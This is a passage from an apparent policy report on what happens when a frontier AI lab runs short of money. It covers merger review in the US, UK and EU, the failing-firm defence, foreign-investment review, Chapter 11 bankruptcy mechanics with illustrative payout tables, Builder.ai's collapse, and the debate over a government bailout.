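Nvidia's deal with Groq is the main test so far. The Justice Department opened an inquiry soon after the companies announced the deal and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to TNW's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. The department could seek fines, but TNW thinks Nvidia is unlikely to have to undo the deal. Nvidia can argue that Groq still exists and can license its technology to others. The government would have to show that the deal worked like a merger even though Groq stayed independent.

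If fines are the worst outcome, a rich buyer could treat them as part of the price. By the time an investigation ends, the staff will have worked for the buyer for a year or more, and nobody can order them back to their old employer.

### Merger review in the UK and the EU

The CMA has gone further than the US agencies by deciding that hiring a team can itself be a merger. Microsoft argued that Inflection's employees had each chosen to accept a job, and that Inflection had kept its products and technology. The CMA disagreed, reasoning that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete without the people who develop it, so a team with the relevant know-how can amount to a business.

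The CMA then approved the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. Counting OpenAI as part of Microsoft, it estimated that Microsoft and Inflection together had 60% to 70% of UK visits to the chatbot websites in its data, with Inflection contributing no more than five percentage points. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had struggled to gain users, and rivals could easily copy its features. A buyer could use the same argument for a small lab but not for ChatGPT.

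The CMA decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's existing partnership with OpenAI didn't qualify for a merger investigation (*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023), but it could still review a full takeover. UK law recognises three levels of control, and the lowest is "material influence", as the law firm Weil explains. The CMA said in the Inflection case that Microsoft had gained this level of influence over OpenAI in 2019. Moving from material influence to full ownership would be a new change of control.

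The EU tests whether a merger would significantly impede effective competition. If it would, the companies can offer remedies, such as changes to the deal, and the European Commission can prohibit the merger if these are inadequate (European Commission, 2026). In the sale of a lab, a remedy might be a promise to keep selling computing capacity to competitors on fair terms.

The European Commission has adopted new merger guidelines for deals notified after 1 January 2027, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). They are more favourable than the previous guidelines to mergers that help companies grow and invest, but they also cover "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a possible future rival and shuts it down.

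The new "innovation shield" for harmless deals involving research and start-ups would probably do little for the richest buyers. The April draft excluded "gatekeepers", the large platforms with special duties under EU law, according to Skadden's *EC’s Draft Merger Guidelines Open New Arguments for Merger Parties* (2026). The gatekeepers include Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Nvidia isn't a gatekeeper, but the draft also excluded the largest company in the relevant market if it was buying a start-up with a research project.

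The EU's power to stop a licence-and-hire deal is less clear. TNW argues that neither a licence nor a round of hiring counts as a merger by itself. In 2024 the Commission regarded Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger in substance, but it dropped the matter after member states withdrew their requests for an investigation. Torys reports that the Commission is now encouraging member states to refer such deals even when they fall below the usual thresholds.

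### The failing-firm defence

The companies could argue that blocking the sale wouldn't preserve competition, because the lab would disappear anyway. The US Supreme Court accepted this argument in 1930, when it allowed International Shoe to keep a competitor that had been close to collapse. Merging companies rarely succeed with this argument, because they have to prove every part of it.

#### Imminent failure

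The lab must be unable to meet its financial obligations in the near future. Losses or falling sales alone aren't enough. OpenAI couldn't meet this condition in late 2026, because it had plenty of cash. A lab with large losses but enough cash for 18 months would also have trouble, since regulators could say it had time to cut spending or find investors.

The CMA faced this problem with Deliveroo, a loss-making food delivery company that Amazon wanted to invest in. In April 2020 the CMA provisionally accepted that Deliveroo would fail without the money. About two months later, after Deliveroo's business had improved, the CMA abandoned that reasoning, though it eventually approved the investment on other grounds. A lab's prospects could change just as quickly after a successful model release or a new funding round.

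If the lab waits until failure is certain before seeking a buyer, it may not survive the regulators' review of the sale. The hypothetical lab in the earlier runway example burns $22 billion a year after cuts, so it would burn about $18 billion during a ten-month investigation, and its staff and customers would have good reason to leave in the meantime. The buyer might have to lend the lab that money before regulators approved the deal, without yet having control of it.

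#### No prospect of reorganisation

The lab must also have little or no chance of recovering through a restructuring. This would be hard to show for a company like Anthropic, which earns far more from its customers than it spends on serving them. If such a lab got into trouble by ordering too much computing capacity, cancelling some of its contracts might make it profitable.

OpenAI would have a better argument, because it is much further from covering its costs. But regulators would ask whether it could survive as a smaller company that kept ChatGPT and stopped training the largest models. Stability AI, for example, survived after its suppliers forgave its debts and it left the frontier. The buyer would have to argue that the lab couldn't restructure in a similar way, which is a much stronger claim than that it couldn't remain at the frontier.

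#### No less harmful buyer

Finally, the lab must have made a genuine effort to find a buyer that would harm competition less. Under the US guidelines, any offer above the liquidation value of the assets counts as a reasonable alternative, even if a large technology company has offered much more. Liquidation value is what the assets would fetch if the company closed and sold them.

This condition could cost the lab's owners billions of dollars. Suppose the lab's assets would fetch $10 billion in liquidation, Google offers $100 billion and a group of investment funds offers $15 billion. Because the funds' offer is above the liquidation value, Google could not use the failing-firm defence. The owners could still try to sell to Google, but they would have to show that the merger itself was harmless.

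The failing-firm defence is weakest when only one lab is in trouble, because investors and smaller technology companies could still bid. It is more convincing in a general funding drought, when a lab might contact every plausible buyer and get only one offer. Regulators would then have to choose between a more concentrated industry and a lab that closes or breaks up. They might also doubt that closure would take the lab's assets off the market, since its researchers could join several competitors and its computers could serve other customers.

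UK and EU regulators use similar tests, and both ask whether the company would leave the market and whether a less harmful buyer exists. AlixPartners' *The European Commission's consultation on draft new Merger Guidelines* (2026) says the EU's draft guidelines added some helpful detail on failing firms, but calls for more on companies that would stay in business and compete less strongly. Guidance on these weakened companies could matter more to a lab than guidance on outright failure, because a lab that has stopped training may stay open for years while its models fall further behind.

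A buyer can make a similar argument in the US without using the failing-firm defence. It could say that the lab will be a weaker competitor than its current market share suggests because it can't pay for another generation of models. The buyer wouldn't have to prove that the lab was about to collapse, but regulators would still ask whether somebody else could fund those models.

### Foreign buyers

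The richest possible buyers are American, but a lab might also seek a buyer in Japan or among state-backed funds in the Gulf. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, would examine a foreign purchase of a US lab for risks to national security. It can impose conditions, and the president can block the deal or order the buyer to sell the lab.

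The committee can also review some minority investments in companies with sensitive technology or personal data, for instance if the investor gets a board seat or access to technical secrets. A foreign fund could give up those rights to make its rescue easier to approve, but it would then have less control over how the lab spent the money. A full review can take about three and a half months, including the president's decision, and the hypothetical lab would burn more than $6 billion in that time.

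The purchase of U.S. Steel by Japan's Nippon Steel shows how political such a review can become. President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025, but President Trump allowed it that June after Nippon agreed to a national security agreement and a "golden share" that gives the US government a veto over certain decisions. A frontier lab is at least as sensitive as a steelmaker, so SoftBank or a Gulf fund could expect similar demands. A Chinese buyer would have almost no chance of approval.

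Other governments could intervene too. The UK requires buyers to report purchases of more than 25% of certain AI businesses, and EU member states run their own reviews. A foreign company that only licensed a lab's technology and hired its staff might avoid some of these rules, but US export controls could still stop it from taking the technology abroad.

National security review can also help an American buyer with its antitrust case. A Gulf fund with no AI models of its own might be the buyer that would harm competition least. If the US government blocked the fund from buying the lab, a company such as Microsoft or Google could more easily argue that nobody else could save it.

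## What would a bankruptcy court do with a lab?

A lab that can't find a rescuer or a buyer in time can file for bankruptcy. Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets an insolvent company keep operating under a court's supervision while it reorganises its debts or sells its business. Under Chapter 7, the company closes and a trustee sells what it owns. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bankruptcy Basics* (2022), US bankruptcy law mainly aims to free debtors from obligations they can't meet and to get creditors as much of their money as possible.

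Courts have often applied these rules, but almost never to AI developers. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) reports "virtually no" bankruptcy cases that show how judges will treat AI assets. Predictions about a lab therefore rest on the text of the law and on the bankruptcies of other kinds of company.

### What directors owe to creditors

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies. Under Delaware law, directors run a solvent company for the benefit of its shareholders, even when insolvency is close. Once the company is insolvent, the directors still owe their duties to the company, but creditors can sue them on its behalf. The Delaware Supreme Court set out this rule in *Gheewalla* in 2007. Directors don't have to close an insolvent company at once, and courts rarely punish an honest, informed decision to keep going.

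It can be hard to tell when a lab becomes insolvent. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of obligations don't make it insolvent, because it will receive computing capacity in return for most of the money. But if the market price of computing fell far below what a lab had agreed to pay, its debts could exceed its assets before it missed a payment.

Insolvency also gives shareholders a reason to gamble. Suppose a lab has $30 billion and owes $40 billion. It could spend $10 billion on a training run that has a 10% chance of making the company worth $100 billion. If the run fails, $20 billion is left. The shareholders get nothing if the lab closes today, but the gamble gives them $6 billion on average. It also cuts the creditors' average recovery from $30 billion to $22 billion.

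A lab in that position might also hurry its safety testing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that loss-making AI start-ups probably fear falling behind competitors more than being sued over a rare disaster.

### The first weeks

A bankruptcy filing immediately stops most attempts to collect old debts. Under this "automatic stay", creditors can't seize the lab's bank accounts or continue most lawsuits against it. A cloud supplier generally can't cancel its contract over old unpaid bills either, although the lab has to pay for the computing it uses after the filing. Regulators can still enforce safety laws.

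Secured creditors can ask the court for an exception to the freeze on debt collection. According to *Chapter 11*, a guide from the U.S. federal judiciary, they may get one if the collateral is worth less than the debt and the company doesn't need it to reorganise. Lenders might recover idle training chips this way, but probably not the chips that serve paying customers.

The lab's managers usually stay in charge, but now have a duty to protect the interests of creditors as a group. The court can replace them with a trustee for fraud or gross mismanagement, but rarely does. A Justice Department official appoints a committee of creditors, normally the seven with the largest unsecured claims. In OpenAI's case these might include Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. The committee can investigate the business, so the court would probably have to stop members that sell competing models from seeing the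 lab's technical secrets.

The lab then needs cash to keep running. It can't spend money that it has pledged to a lender unless the lender or the court agrees. The court can help the lab attract a new lender by ranking the new loan ahead of the old unsecured debts or securing it on the lab's assets. It can also rank the new loan ahead of existing secured creditors if it finds that those creditors still have enough protection. The new lender might be an investment fund, a hyperscaler that wants to buy the lab, or a government.

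How much the lab must borrow depends largely on how soon it can stop paying for computers it doesn't need. The lab in the earlier runway example burns $22 billion a year after its cuts, and $15 billion of that goes on idle computers. A three-month bankruptcy would consume $5.5 billion at that rate. If the lab stopped paying for the idle computers on the first day, it would need less than $2 billion, plus legal fees.

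The lab can also recover some payments it made before filing. These generally include payments that favoured one creditor over the others in the 90 days before filing, or in the year before filing if the creditor was an insider. Insiders include directors, officers and any company that holds at least 20% of the votes. Microsoft could be an insider if it still owns about 27% of OpenAI. The law protects payments made in the ordinary course of business, which would cover most of what OpenAI pays Microsoft. A large payment of overdue bills a few months before bankruptcy would be much less safe from recovery.

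### Which contracts the lab keeps

Chapter 11 lets a lab get out of a compute commitment without the supplier's consent, which it can't do outside bankruptcy. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* classifies cloud and chip rental agreements as executory contracts, meaning that both sides still have important obligations to perform. The lab can keep or reject such a contract, and can often transfer it to a buyer.

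To keep a contract, the lab has to pay the overdue bills and show that it can pay future ones. It must keep the whole contract, so it can't keep only the two cheapest years of a ten-year deal. It can usually wait until late in the case to decide, but for a building lease it has at most 210 days unless the landlord allows more.

If the lab rejects the contract, the law treats this as a breach. The lab stops using and paying for the capacity, and the supplier gets a claim for damages. For a lease, this is a general unsecured claim, which the lab pays only after secured, administrative and priority claims (Mintz, 2025).

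Suppliers sometimes argue for higher priority in repayment. In the bankruptcy of the ethanol producer Abengoa Bioenergy, the supplier Encore Energy Services asked for the priority given to the costs of running a company during its bankruptcy. The court refused in September 2025 and treated claims for damages from rejected contracts as general unsecured debts (ABI's *Abengoa Bioenergy US Holding LLC, In re* (2025)).

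The size of the claim depends on what the supplier can earn from the freed capacity. Suppose Anthropic rejected the contracts that commit it to pay Microsoft, Google and Amazon at least $281 billion. The suppliers would lose little if they quickly rented out the capacity at the same price, but about $84 billion if they got 30% less. The contracts may set formulas for damages, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel expects disputes over "take-or-pay" terms, which make a customer pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. The U.S. Code's *Allowance of claims or interests* requires the court to estimate an uncertain claim if calculating it exactly would unduly delay the case.

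A lab can also do harm by keeping too large a computing contract. If it formally adopts the contract and fails again a few months later, the supplier's damages generally rank as a cost of the bankruptcy, ahead of all ordinary unsecured claims. A lab that is unsure how much computing it needs would do better to negotiate a smaller contract before adopting it.

The lab may have trouble keeping some contracts it wants. Patent and copyright licences usually can't move to another company without the owner's consent. In some federal circuits, a bankrupt company can't even keep such a licence for its own use without that consent. Morgan Lewis lists the circuits that cover Delaware and California among them. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably file in one of those two states, since they are incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco. They train their own models, so they depend on other companies'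 licences less than most AI start-ups do, but the owners of licensed software or training data could still demand a high price for their consent.

### Selling the business

A bankrupt lab can sell its business under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets the court approve a sale free of old claims. Creditors then have claims on the proceeds instead of the assets. The lab typically signs a deal with one bidder before inviting higher offers in an auction. The process can take as little as 30 to 90 days, according to Compute Law Blog.

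The buyer can choose which computing contracts to take, and the court can transfer many of them even if their terms forbid it. Bankruptcy shortens the first stage of US merger review from 30 days to 15, but it doesn't shorten an in-depth investigation, so a sale to Google or Meta could still take many months.

A company that lent the lab money during the case has an advantage in the auction. If it made an $8 billion loan secured on the lab's assets, it can usually offer to cancel the loan as part of its bid, while other bidders must pay the full price in cash. A hyperscaler could use such a loan as a first step towards buying the lab.

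Customers' conversations with a chatbot may be among a lab's most valuable assets and among the hardest to sell. If selling personal information would break the lab's privacy policy, the court can approve the sale only after appointing a privacy ombudsman and holding a hearing. Baker Donelson points to the 2025 bankruptcy of 23andMe, which tried to sell the genetic data of millions of customers. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission intervened. The court eventually approved a sale to a nonprofit affiliated with the founder and held that state privacy laws still applied.

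The value of a lab's assets to a buyer may depend on several other agreements. Morency (2026) recommends treating AI assets as "interdependent bundles", because a model can lose much of its value without the data, licences and services it relies on.

### Reorganising instead of selling

The alternative to a sale is a plan that keeps the company operating with less debt, often by giving creditors most of its shares. For the first 120 days, only the lab can propose a plan, and the court can extend that period to 18 months.

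Creditors vote on the plan in groups. A group accepts if more than half of the creditors who vote are in favour and they hold at least two-thirds of the money owed to those voting. The result also binds those who voted against. This solves a problem from earlier rescue talks, where each supplier wants the others to make the concessions. If one group refuses, the court can sometimes impose the plan on it, but only if at least one group that is taking a loss has accepted, not counting insiders' votes.

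The court must also find that the lab is unlikely to fail again soon, which would be hard to show for a lab that needs new investors every year to pay for training.

If the lab keeps losing money and has no realistic chance of recovery, its creditors can ask the court to move the case to Chapter 7. A trustee then takes over and usually closes the business. Customers would lose their service and move to other labs, so the trustee would sell the models without the revenue that made them valuable. A lab can avoid this by winding itself up under Chapter 11, which often gets a better price for the assets.

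### Who gets paid

Secured creditors are paid first, up to the value of their collateral. The costs of the case come next, including loans and bills incurred after the filing, followed by priority claims such as some taxes and up to $17,150 of recent wages per employee. General unsecured creditors share what remains in proportion to their claims, and shareholders come last.

In this invented example, a lab sells its business for $60 billion.

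| Claim | Amount owed | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|
| New loan during the bankruptcy | $8bn | $8bn |
| Older secured loans | $18bn | $18bn |
| Costs of the case | $2bn | $2bn |
| Cancelled computing contracts | $140bn | $28bn |
| Other unsecured claims | $20bn | $4bn |
| Shares | – | nothing |

The first three groups take $28 billion. The other $32 billion goes to creditors with $160 billion of unsecured claims, so they get 20 cents on the dollar. If the business sold for $44 billion instead, they would get 10 cents, because the groups ahead of them would still take $28 billion.

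Shareholders would get something only if the price was above $188 billion. OpenAI's shareholders include the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and the foundation could lose both its stake and its control.

These numbers also matter in talks before a bankruptcy. A supplier that expects a $50 billion claim and a payout of 20 cents on the dollar would expect to recover $10 billion, plus whatever it earns from other tenants. It should prefer any reliable offer that leaves it better off than that, even one that cancels most of the contract.

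### When the law limits a supplier's claim

The payout would change considerably if the cancelled contracts counted as leases of buildings. Under section 502(b)(6), a landlord can claim overdue rent plus future rent for the longer of one year or 15% of the remaining term, up to three years. This means a landlord can claim one year of future rent if the lease has five years left, 18 months if it has ten, and three years if it has 20.

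Suppose the lab in the example had agreed to pay its computing suppliers $20 billion a year for ten years. The suppliers expect to recover $60 billion of the $200 billion from new tenants, which leaves the $140 billion claim in the table. If the cap applied, they could claim only 18 months of rent, or $30 billion. Total unsecured claims would fall from $160 billion to $50 billion, and each creditor would get 64 cents on the dollar. The suppliers would receive $19.2 billion instead of $28 billion, and the other unsecured creditors would receive $12.8 billion instead of $4 billion.

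Shareholders could benefit too, since they would get something at any price above $78 billion. In November 2025 a 23andMe landlord objected to a plan that capped the landlord's claim but might leave money for shareholders. The court overruled the objection and applied the cap even though the company might be able to pay everyone in full (Jones Day, 2026).

The cap covers only leases of real property (land and buildings). OpenAI's 20-year lease of a data centre in Ohio would probably qualify. Anthropic's minimum payments for cloud services almost certainly wouldn't, and neither would a simple rental of chips. Contracts that bundle a building, power and computers into one price are harder to classify. A lab's other creditors would argue that such a contract is mainly a lease of a building, and the supplier would argue that it sells a computing service. Courts have little experience with these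 contracts, and a lot of money could depend on how they rule.

A court may also treat a lease as a loan. Under the official notes to the U.S. Code, courts should look at the economic substance of the deal. If the tenant takes on nearly all the risks of ownership and can keep the property at the end for almost nothing, the "landlord" is really a lender and the cap doesn't apply. Courts make a similar distinction for leased equipment. A supplier whose chip lease counted as a loan might have a secured claim for what the chips were worth and an unsecured claim for the rest of the debt.

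A landlord can protect itself by getting a guarantee from a stronger company. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) describes data centre bonds that rely on a hyperscaler's guarantee because the tenant has no credit rating. The guarantor still has to pay after a bankrupt tenant rejects its lease, according to the law firm Proskauer. The cap also prevents the guarantor from claiming the full amount back from the lab, so the guarantor bears the loss. A large security deposit is less useful, because courts have held that a landlord can keep it only up to the amount of the capped claim.

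### People with injury or copyright claims

People a lab has harmed usually rank with its unsecured suppliers. In the example, someone with a $10 million injury claim would get $2 million from the lab. The stay would also halt their lawsuit, at least temporarily, and anyone who missed the court's deadline for claims might get nothing.

Insurance may cover some of the gap. Trout reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI failures seen so far, such as false statements by a chatbot. But insurers are adding exclusions for AI, and he thinks policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

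For a larger disaster, Trout considers a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that a company could insure itself for. He concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay it, but that it could plausibly bankrupt many of the smaller developers. He is less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, because they might be able to raise the money from investors.

Trout's figures date from mid-2025, and both labs now have enough cash to pay $20 billion. But a lab that could no longer raise money from investors would have used up much of its cash, so his warning would apply to it again. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though he doesn't think the inability to pay is the main reason labs take too little care.

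A disaster could cost far more than $20 billion. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, as one comparison. If victims had $125 billion of claims against the lab in the example, unsecured claims would rise to $285 billion. Unsecured creditors would get about 11 cents on the dollar, so the victims would recover about $14 billion.

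Friedman wants the other frontier developers to pay whatever the responsible company can't, with the riskier ones paying more. This would give them a reason to watch each other's safety practices. A company might take more risks if its competitors had to cover part of the cost, so Friedman would mainly rely on making the responsible company pay everything it could first. But if funding had dried up for the whole industry, several of the other labs might also be unable to pay.

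People harmed while the lab is operating in bankruptcy are in a better position. Under a 1968 Supreme Court ruling, their claims rank with the costs of the case, so the lab has to pay them before its older unsecured debts. Victims may also be able to sue others who were responsible. In a 2024 case about the drug maker Purdue Pharma, the Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy plan can't protect a company's owners from lawsuits unless the victims consent.

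Copyright owners have an unsecured claim for the lab's past copying. That claim could be large: Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. A sale free of old claims would protect the buyer from most of this liability, but not from liability for any new infringing copies it made.

### The collapse of Builder.ai

Builder.ai was a London company that made apps for businesses, not a frontier lab, but it shows how quickly lenders can end a company before a court gets involved. It was once worth about $1.5 billion and was the largest AI company to collapse since the launch of ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *Builder.ai Files for Bankruptcy After Creditors Seize Accounts* (2025). It had hundreds of human developers and a working code generator that relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*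 found that many reports were false in saying the company had passed off the work of 700 Indian engineers as AI.

In October 2024, Builder.ai borrowed $50 million from a group of lenders led by Viola Credit. Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025) reported that the company had told the lenders to expect sales of $220 million that year, but actual sales were about $50 million.

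A new chief executive, Manpreet Ratia, tried to save the company in spring 2025. Existing investors put in $75 million, and he cut quarterly operating costs from $40 million to $21 million. Amazon's cloud business agreed to accept about half of the $88 million it was owed, in instalments over 18 months. Ratia described these steps in a memo to staff that Silicon Canals reproduced.

In May the lenders took $37 million from Builder.ai's accounts and left it with $5 million, Ratia said in Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025). According to his memo, the lenders cited technical breaches of the loan agreement. The company was burning about $16 million a quarter, so the $42 million it had before the seizure would have lasted almost eight months, not counting the instalments to Amazon. After the seizure it couldn't pay its staff and also broke its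 agreement with Amazon. In June its US holding company filed under Chapter 7 rather than Chapter 11.

If Builder.ai had filed for Chapter 11 a few weeks earlier, the automatic stay would have stopped its lenders from taking the cash. Builder.ai would still have needed the lenders' consent or the court's permission to spend money it had pledged to them, and few people would have wanted to lend more to a company that had misstated its sales so badly.

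The US filing also did little for employees elsewhere. Two months later, BusinessCloud (2025) reported that about 200 former UK staff couldn't claim redundancy money from the government because nobody had started formal insolvency proceedings in Britain. A frontier lab with offices in several countries could leave some staff in the same position unless it also planned filings in those countries.

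OpenAI had no debt in mid-2026. If it borrows as planned, it will become more exposed to this kind of seizure, especially if the lenders can take control of its bank accounts.

### Does Chapter 11 suit a frontier lab?

The best argument for Chapter 11 is that it lets a lab drop costs it can't cut any other way. In the runway example, dropping the idle computers would cut the lab's cash burn by about two-thirds. Airlines and retailers have often used Chapter 11 to drop expensive leases and keep their good routes or shops, and a lab could try to do the same with data centres.

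But a lab's models, unlike an airline's planes, may no longer be useful after a year in bankruptcy. If model weights lose half their value every six months, as in the earlier example, they lose about 30% in three months and 75% in a year. If a longer case lowered the sale price in the payout example from $60 billion to $45 billion and required $5 billion more in new loans, unsecured creditors would get 7.5 cents on the dollar instead of 20.

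Staff may also leave before the case is resolved. Their shares would probably be worthless, rival labs could offer shares that still had value, and California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The lab could ask the court to approve bonuses for researchers who stay, though the law makes such bonuses very difficult to pay to senior executives. Business customers could leave as well.

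The lab's main cloud supplier would have a lot of influence. It might be the largest creditor, run the computers that serve the lab's customers, and want to buy the business. If it held more than a third of the voting claims in its group of creditors, it could stop the group from accepting a plan. The court can disregard a vote cast in bad faith. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld a decision to disregard the vote of DISH Network, which had bought debt of the satellite company DBSD to gain control of it. But it would be much harder to disregard the vote of a supplier that became a creditor through ordinary business.

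The supplier also has reasons to cooperate, especially in a general funding drought, when few other companies would want to rent the computers.

Chapter 11 would probably work well for transferring a lab to a new owner quickly, but poorly for keeping it independent at the frontier. An independent lab would leave court with fewer bills but would still need to raise billions for its next model, from investors who had just watched earlier investors lose everything. A lab that makes a large profit on its existing models has a better chance of staying independent, particularly if it is willing to train less.

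The lab would do best to agree the main terms before it files for bankruptcy. It could sign a deal with a buyer, arrange a new loan and settle with its largest suppliers, then use the court mainly to bind the remaining creditors to the terms. Those talks could take months, and news of them might drive away staff and customers, so the lab would have to start while it still had enough cash to survive a leak.

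## Would a government rescue a lab?

A state rescue uses public money, guarantees or ownership to keep a company or its operations going. A government could step in before a lab files for bankruptcy, or lend to the lab during bankruptcy and influence who buys it. No government has yet had to decide whether to rescue a frontier lab, so the evidence comes from officials' statements, laws that limit government spending, and rescues in other industries. Most of this evidence concerns the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

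### The "backstop" remark

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a federal "backstop", or guarantee, for the company's spending on data centres. The guarantee would let OpenAI borrow more cheaply. Friar retracted the remark less than a day later, according to Quartz.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied on 6 November that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, "others will take its place". US officials said the next day that they weren't considering a backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI didn't want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers shouldn't bail out companies that make bad decisions.

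In a letter of 18 November (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that OpenAI had already asked the White House for "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles". It wanted the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and to provide grants or loan guarantees under the Defense Production Act, a law that supports industries the military depends on. Warren suspected that OpenAI was deliberately becoming so entangled with the government and the economy that the state would have to rescue it. She asked whether officials had prepared any "explicit or implicit backstop".

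In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht argues that critics were too quick to treat such proposals as requests for a bailout. OpenAI was asking for help to build new capacity, not for the government to pay a failing company's bills. But a loan guarantee can become a bailout. If the government guaranteed the debt on a data centre and OpenAI later stopped paying rent, taxpayers would have to cover the lenders' losses.

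### Donated shares bring the lab no cash

In June 2026, President Trump said he was considering ways for the public to become "a partner" in the big AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the White House had discussed the idea with Altman for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund, which might pay dividends to American households. That same week, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

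A month later, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake and had proposed that other US labs do the same. The stake would have been worth about $43 billion at the March valuation of $852 billion, and would be worth $62.5 billion at the autumn valuation of $1.25 trillion.

This is the opposite of a rescue, because value would pass from the lab's shareholders to the public. OpenAI would receive no money for its computing bills, though it might gain political goodwill. In a rescue, the government would buy shares from the lab, which could then spend the money.

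A donated stake could still make a rescue more likely. The public fund would probably lose everything if the lab went bankrupt, and a president who had promised households a dividend would have to explain why it had disappeared. The government would have a financial reason to save a company it also regulates.

### The argument in autumn 2026

As AI shares fell, opponents tried to rule out a rescue. In August, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) had argued in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* that Democrats could build a lasting majority if AI collapsed, but only if they refused to bail out the industry. On 28 October, the Congressional Progressive Caucus announced a Democratic resolution against an AI bailout, led by Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters. The resolution called for failing AI companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy, according to *HOUSE DEMOCRATS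 PROPOSE LETTING AI COMPANIES GO BANKRUPT* (Uniting Now, 2026). Such a resolution expresses an opinion and wouldn't stop a later Congress from approving money for a rescue.

Some conservatives agreed. In *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, Bolt (2026) urged Republicans to take the same position on free-market grounds. On 22 October, Ruberry (2026) reported in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had dismissed the possibility of "systemic" risks from the AI boom.

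President Trump then intervened at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned amid allegations about his personal conduct, and the stock market had fallen. On 22 November Trump called into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return, and the board reinstated him. *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) reports that allies had told Trump that Huang was "too big to fail". The government spent nothing and Nvidia is very profitable, so the episode is weak evidence of whether Trump would fund a lab's losses. It does suggest that he will act quickly, and without Congress, when AI shares are falling.

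Some critics say a bailout has already begun, but the support they point to seems better described as a subsidy. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* cites federal investments, tax credits for data centres, government purchases of AI and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centres. The institute defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, and no frontier lab was close to collapse when it got this help.

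Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, make a more careful version of the argument. They borrow law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser regulation, tax relief or protection from competition. They count as covert both a Senate-approved bill to speed up energy and data centre projects and the securities regulator's August decision to exempt some data centre debt from important rules. These measures could help a lab's suppliers borrow and build more cheaply, but they would do much less for a lab that couldn't pay next month's bills.

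### Who would have to approve the money?

The US Constitution lets the government spend only what Congress has approved. The president can act alone if an existing programme has enough money and its rules cover the lab.

| Instrument | Who decides | Would a large rescue need a vote in Congress? |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and guarantees | A department with a lending programme | Yes, unless the lab fits an existing programme |
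| Buying shares | The president and a department with suitable funds | Probably, although the Intel deal avoided one |
| Advance government contracts | The agency buying the service | Not for ordinary purchases, but yes for tens of billions |
| Tax credits | Congress, with the Treasury writing detailed rules | Yes |
| Emergency central-bank lending | The Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary | No, but it can't be for one company |
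| Takeover | Congress | Yes |

The Energy Department has the largest lending capacity, at hundreds of billions of dollars, though the money is for energy projects. It could finance a power station beside a data centre but would have trouble justifying a loan for a lab's salaries or chip rental.

The Defense Production Act is a closer fit, since the president could argue that the military needs frontier models. But its funds are small compared with a lab's losses. The act also forbids loan guarantees whose main purpose is to prevent an insolvency, unless the president certifies to Congress that the company's failure would directly and substantially harm defence production.

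The easiest way for a government to rescue a lab is through contracts. An agency can buy more AI services without calling it a rescue, and a 1958 law lets the Defense Department make advance payments to important suppliers, although it has to notify Congress about large ones. In 2025 the department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Contracts of that size could help a small lab survive, but the full $200 million would cover less than two days of the $40 billion OpenAI expects to burn in 2027.

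Tax credits are a slow way to help a lab. Most only reduce a company's tax bill, so they are worth little to a lab without profits unless the government pays them out in cash. A credit for building data centres would also go first to the companies that own the buildings, and labs mostly rent.

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Federal Reserve lend to ordinary companies in "unusual and exigent circumstances". After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress banned it from using this power to save a single company. A lending programme must now be open to a broad group of borrowers, exclude insolvent ones and have the Treasury secretary's approval. The Fed therefore couldn't set up a rescue just for OpenAI, but in a general funding drought it could support the market for corporate debt, as it did in 2020. On the same terms, this would mainly help a lab's suppliers, because the 2020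 programme for buying new bonds required an investment-grade rating, which OpenAI lacks but its supplier Oracle still has.

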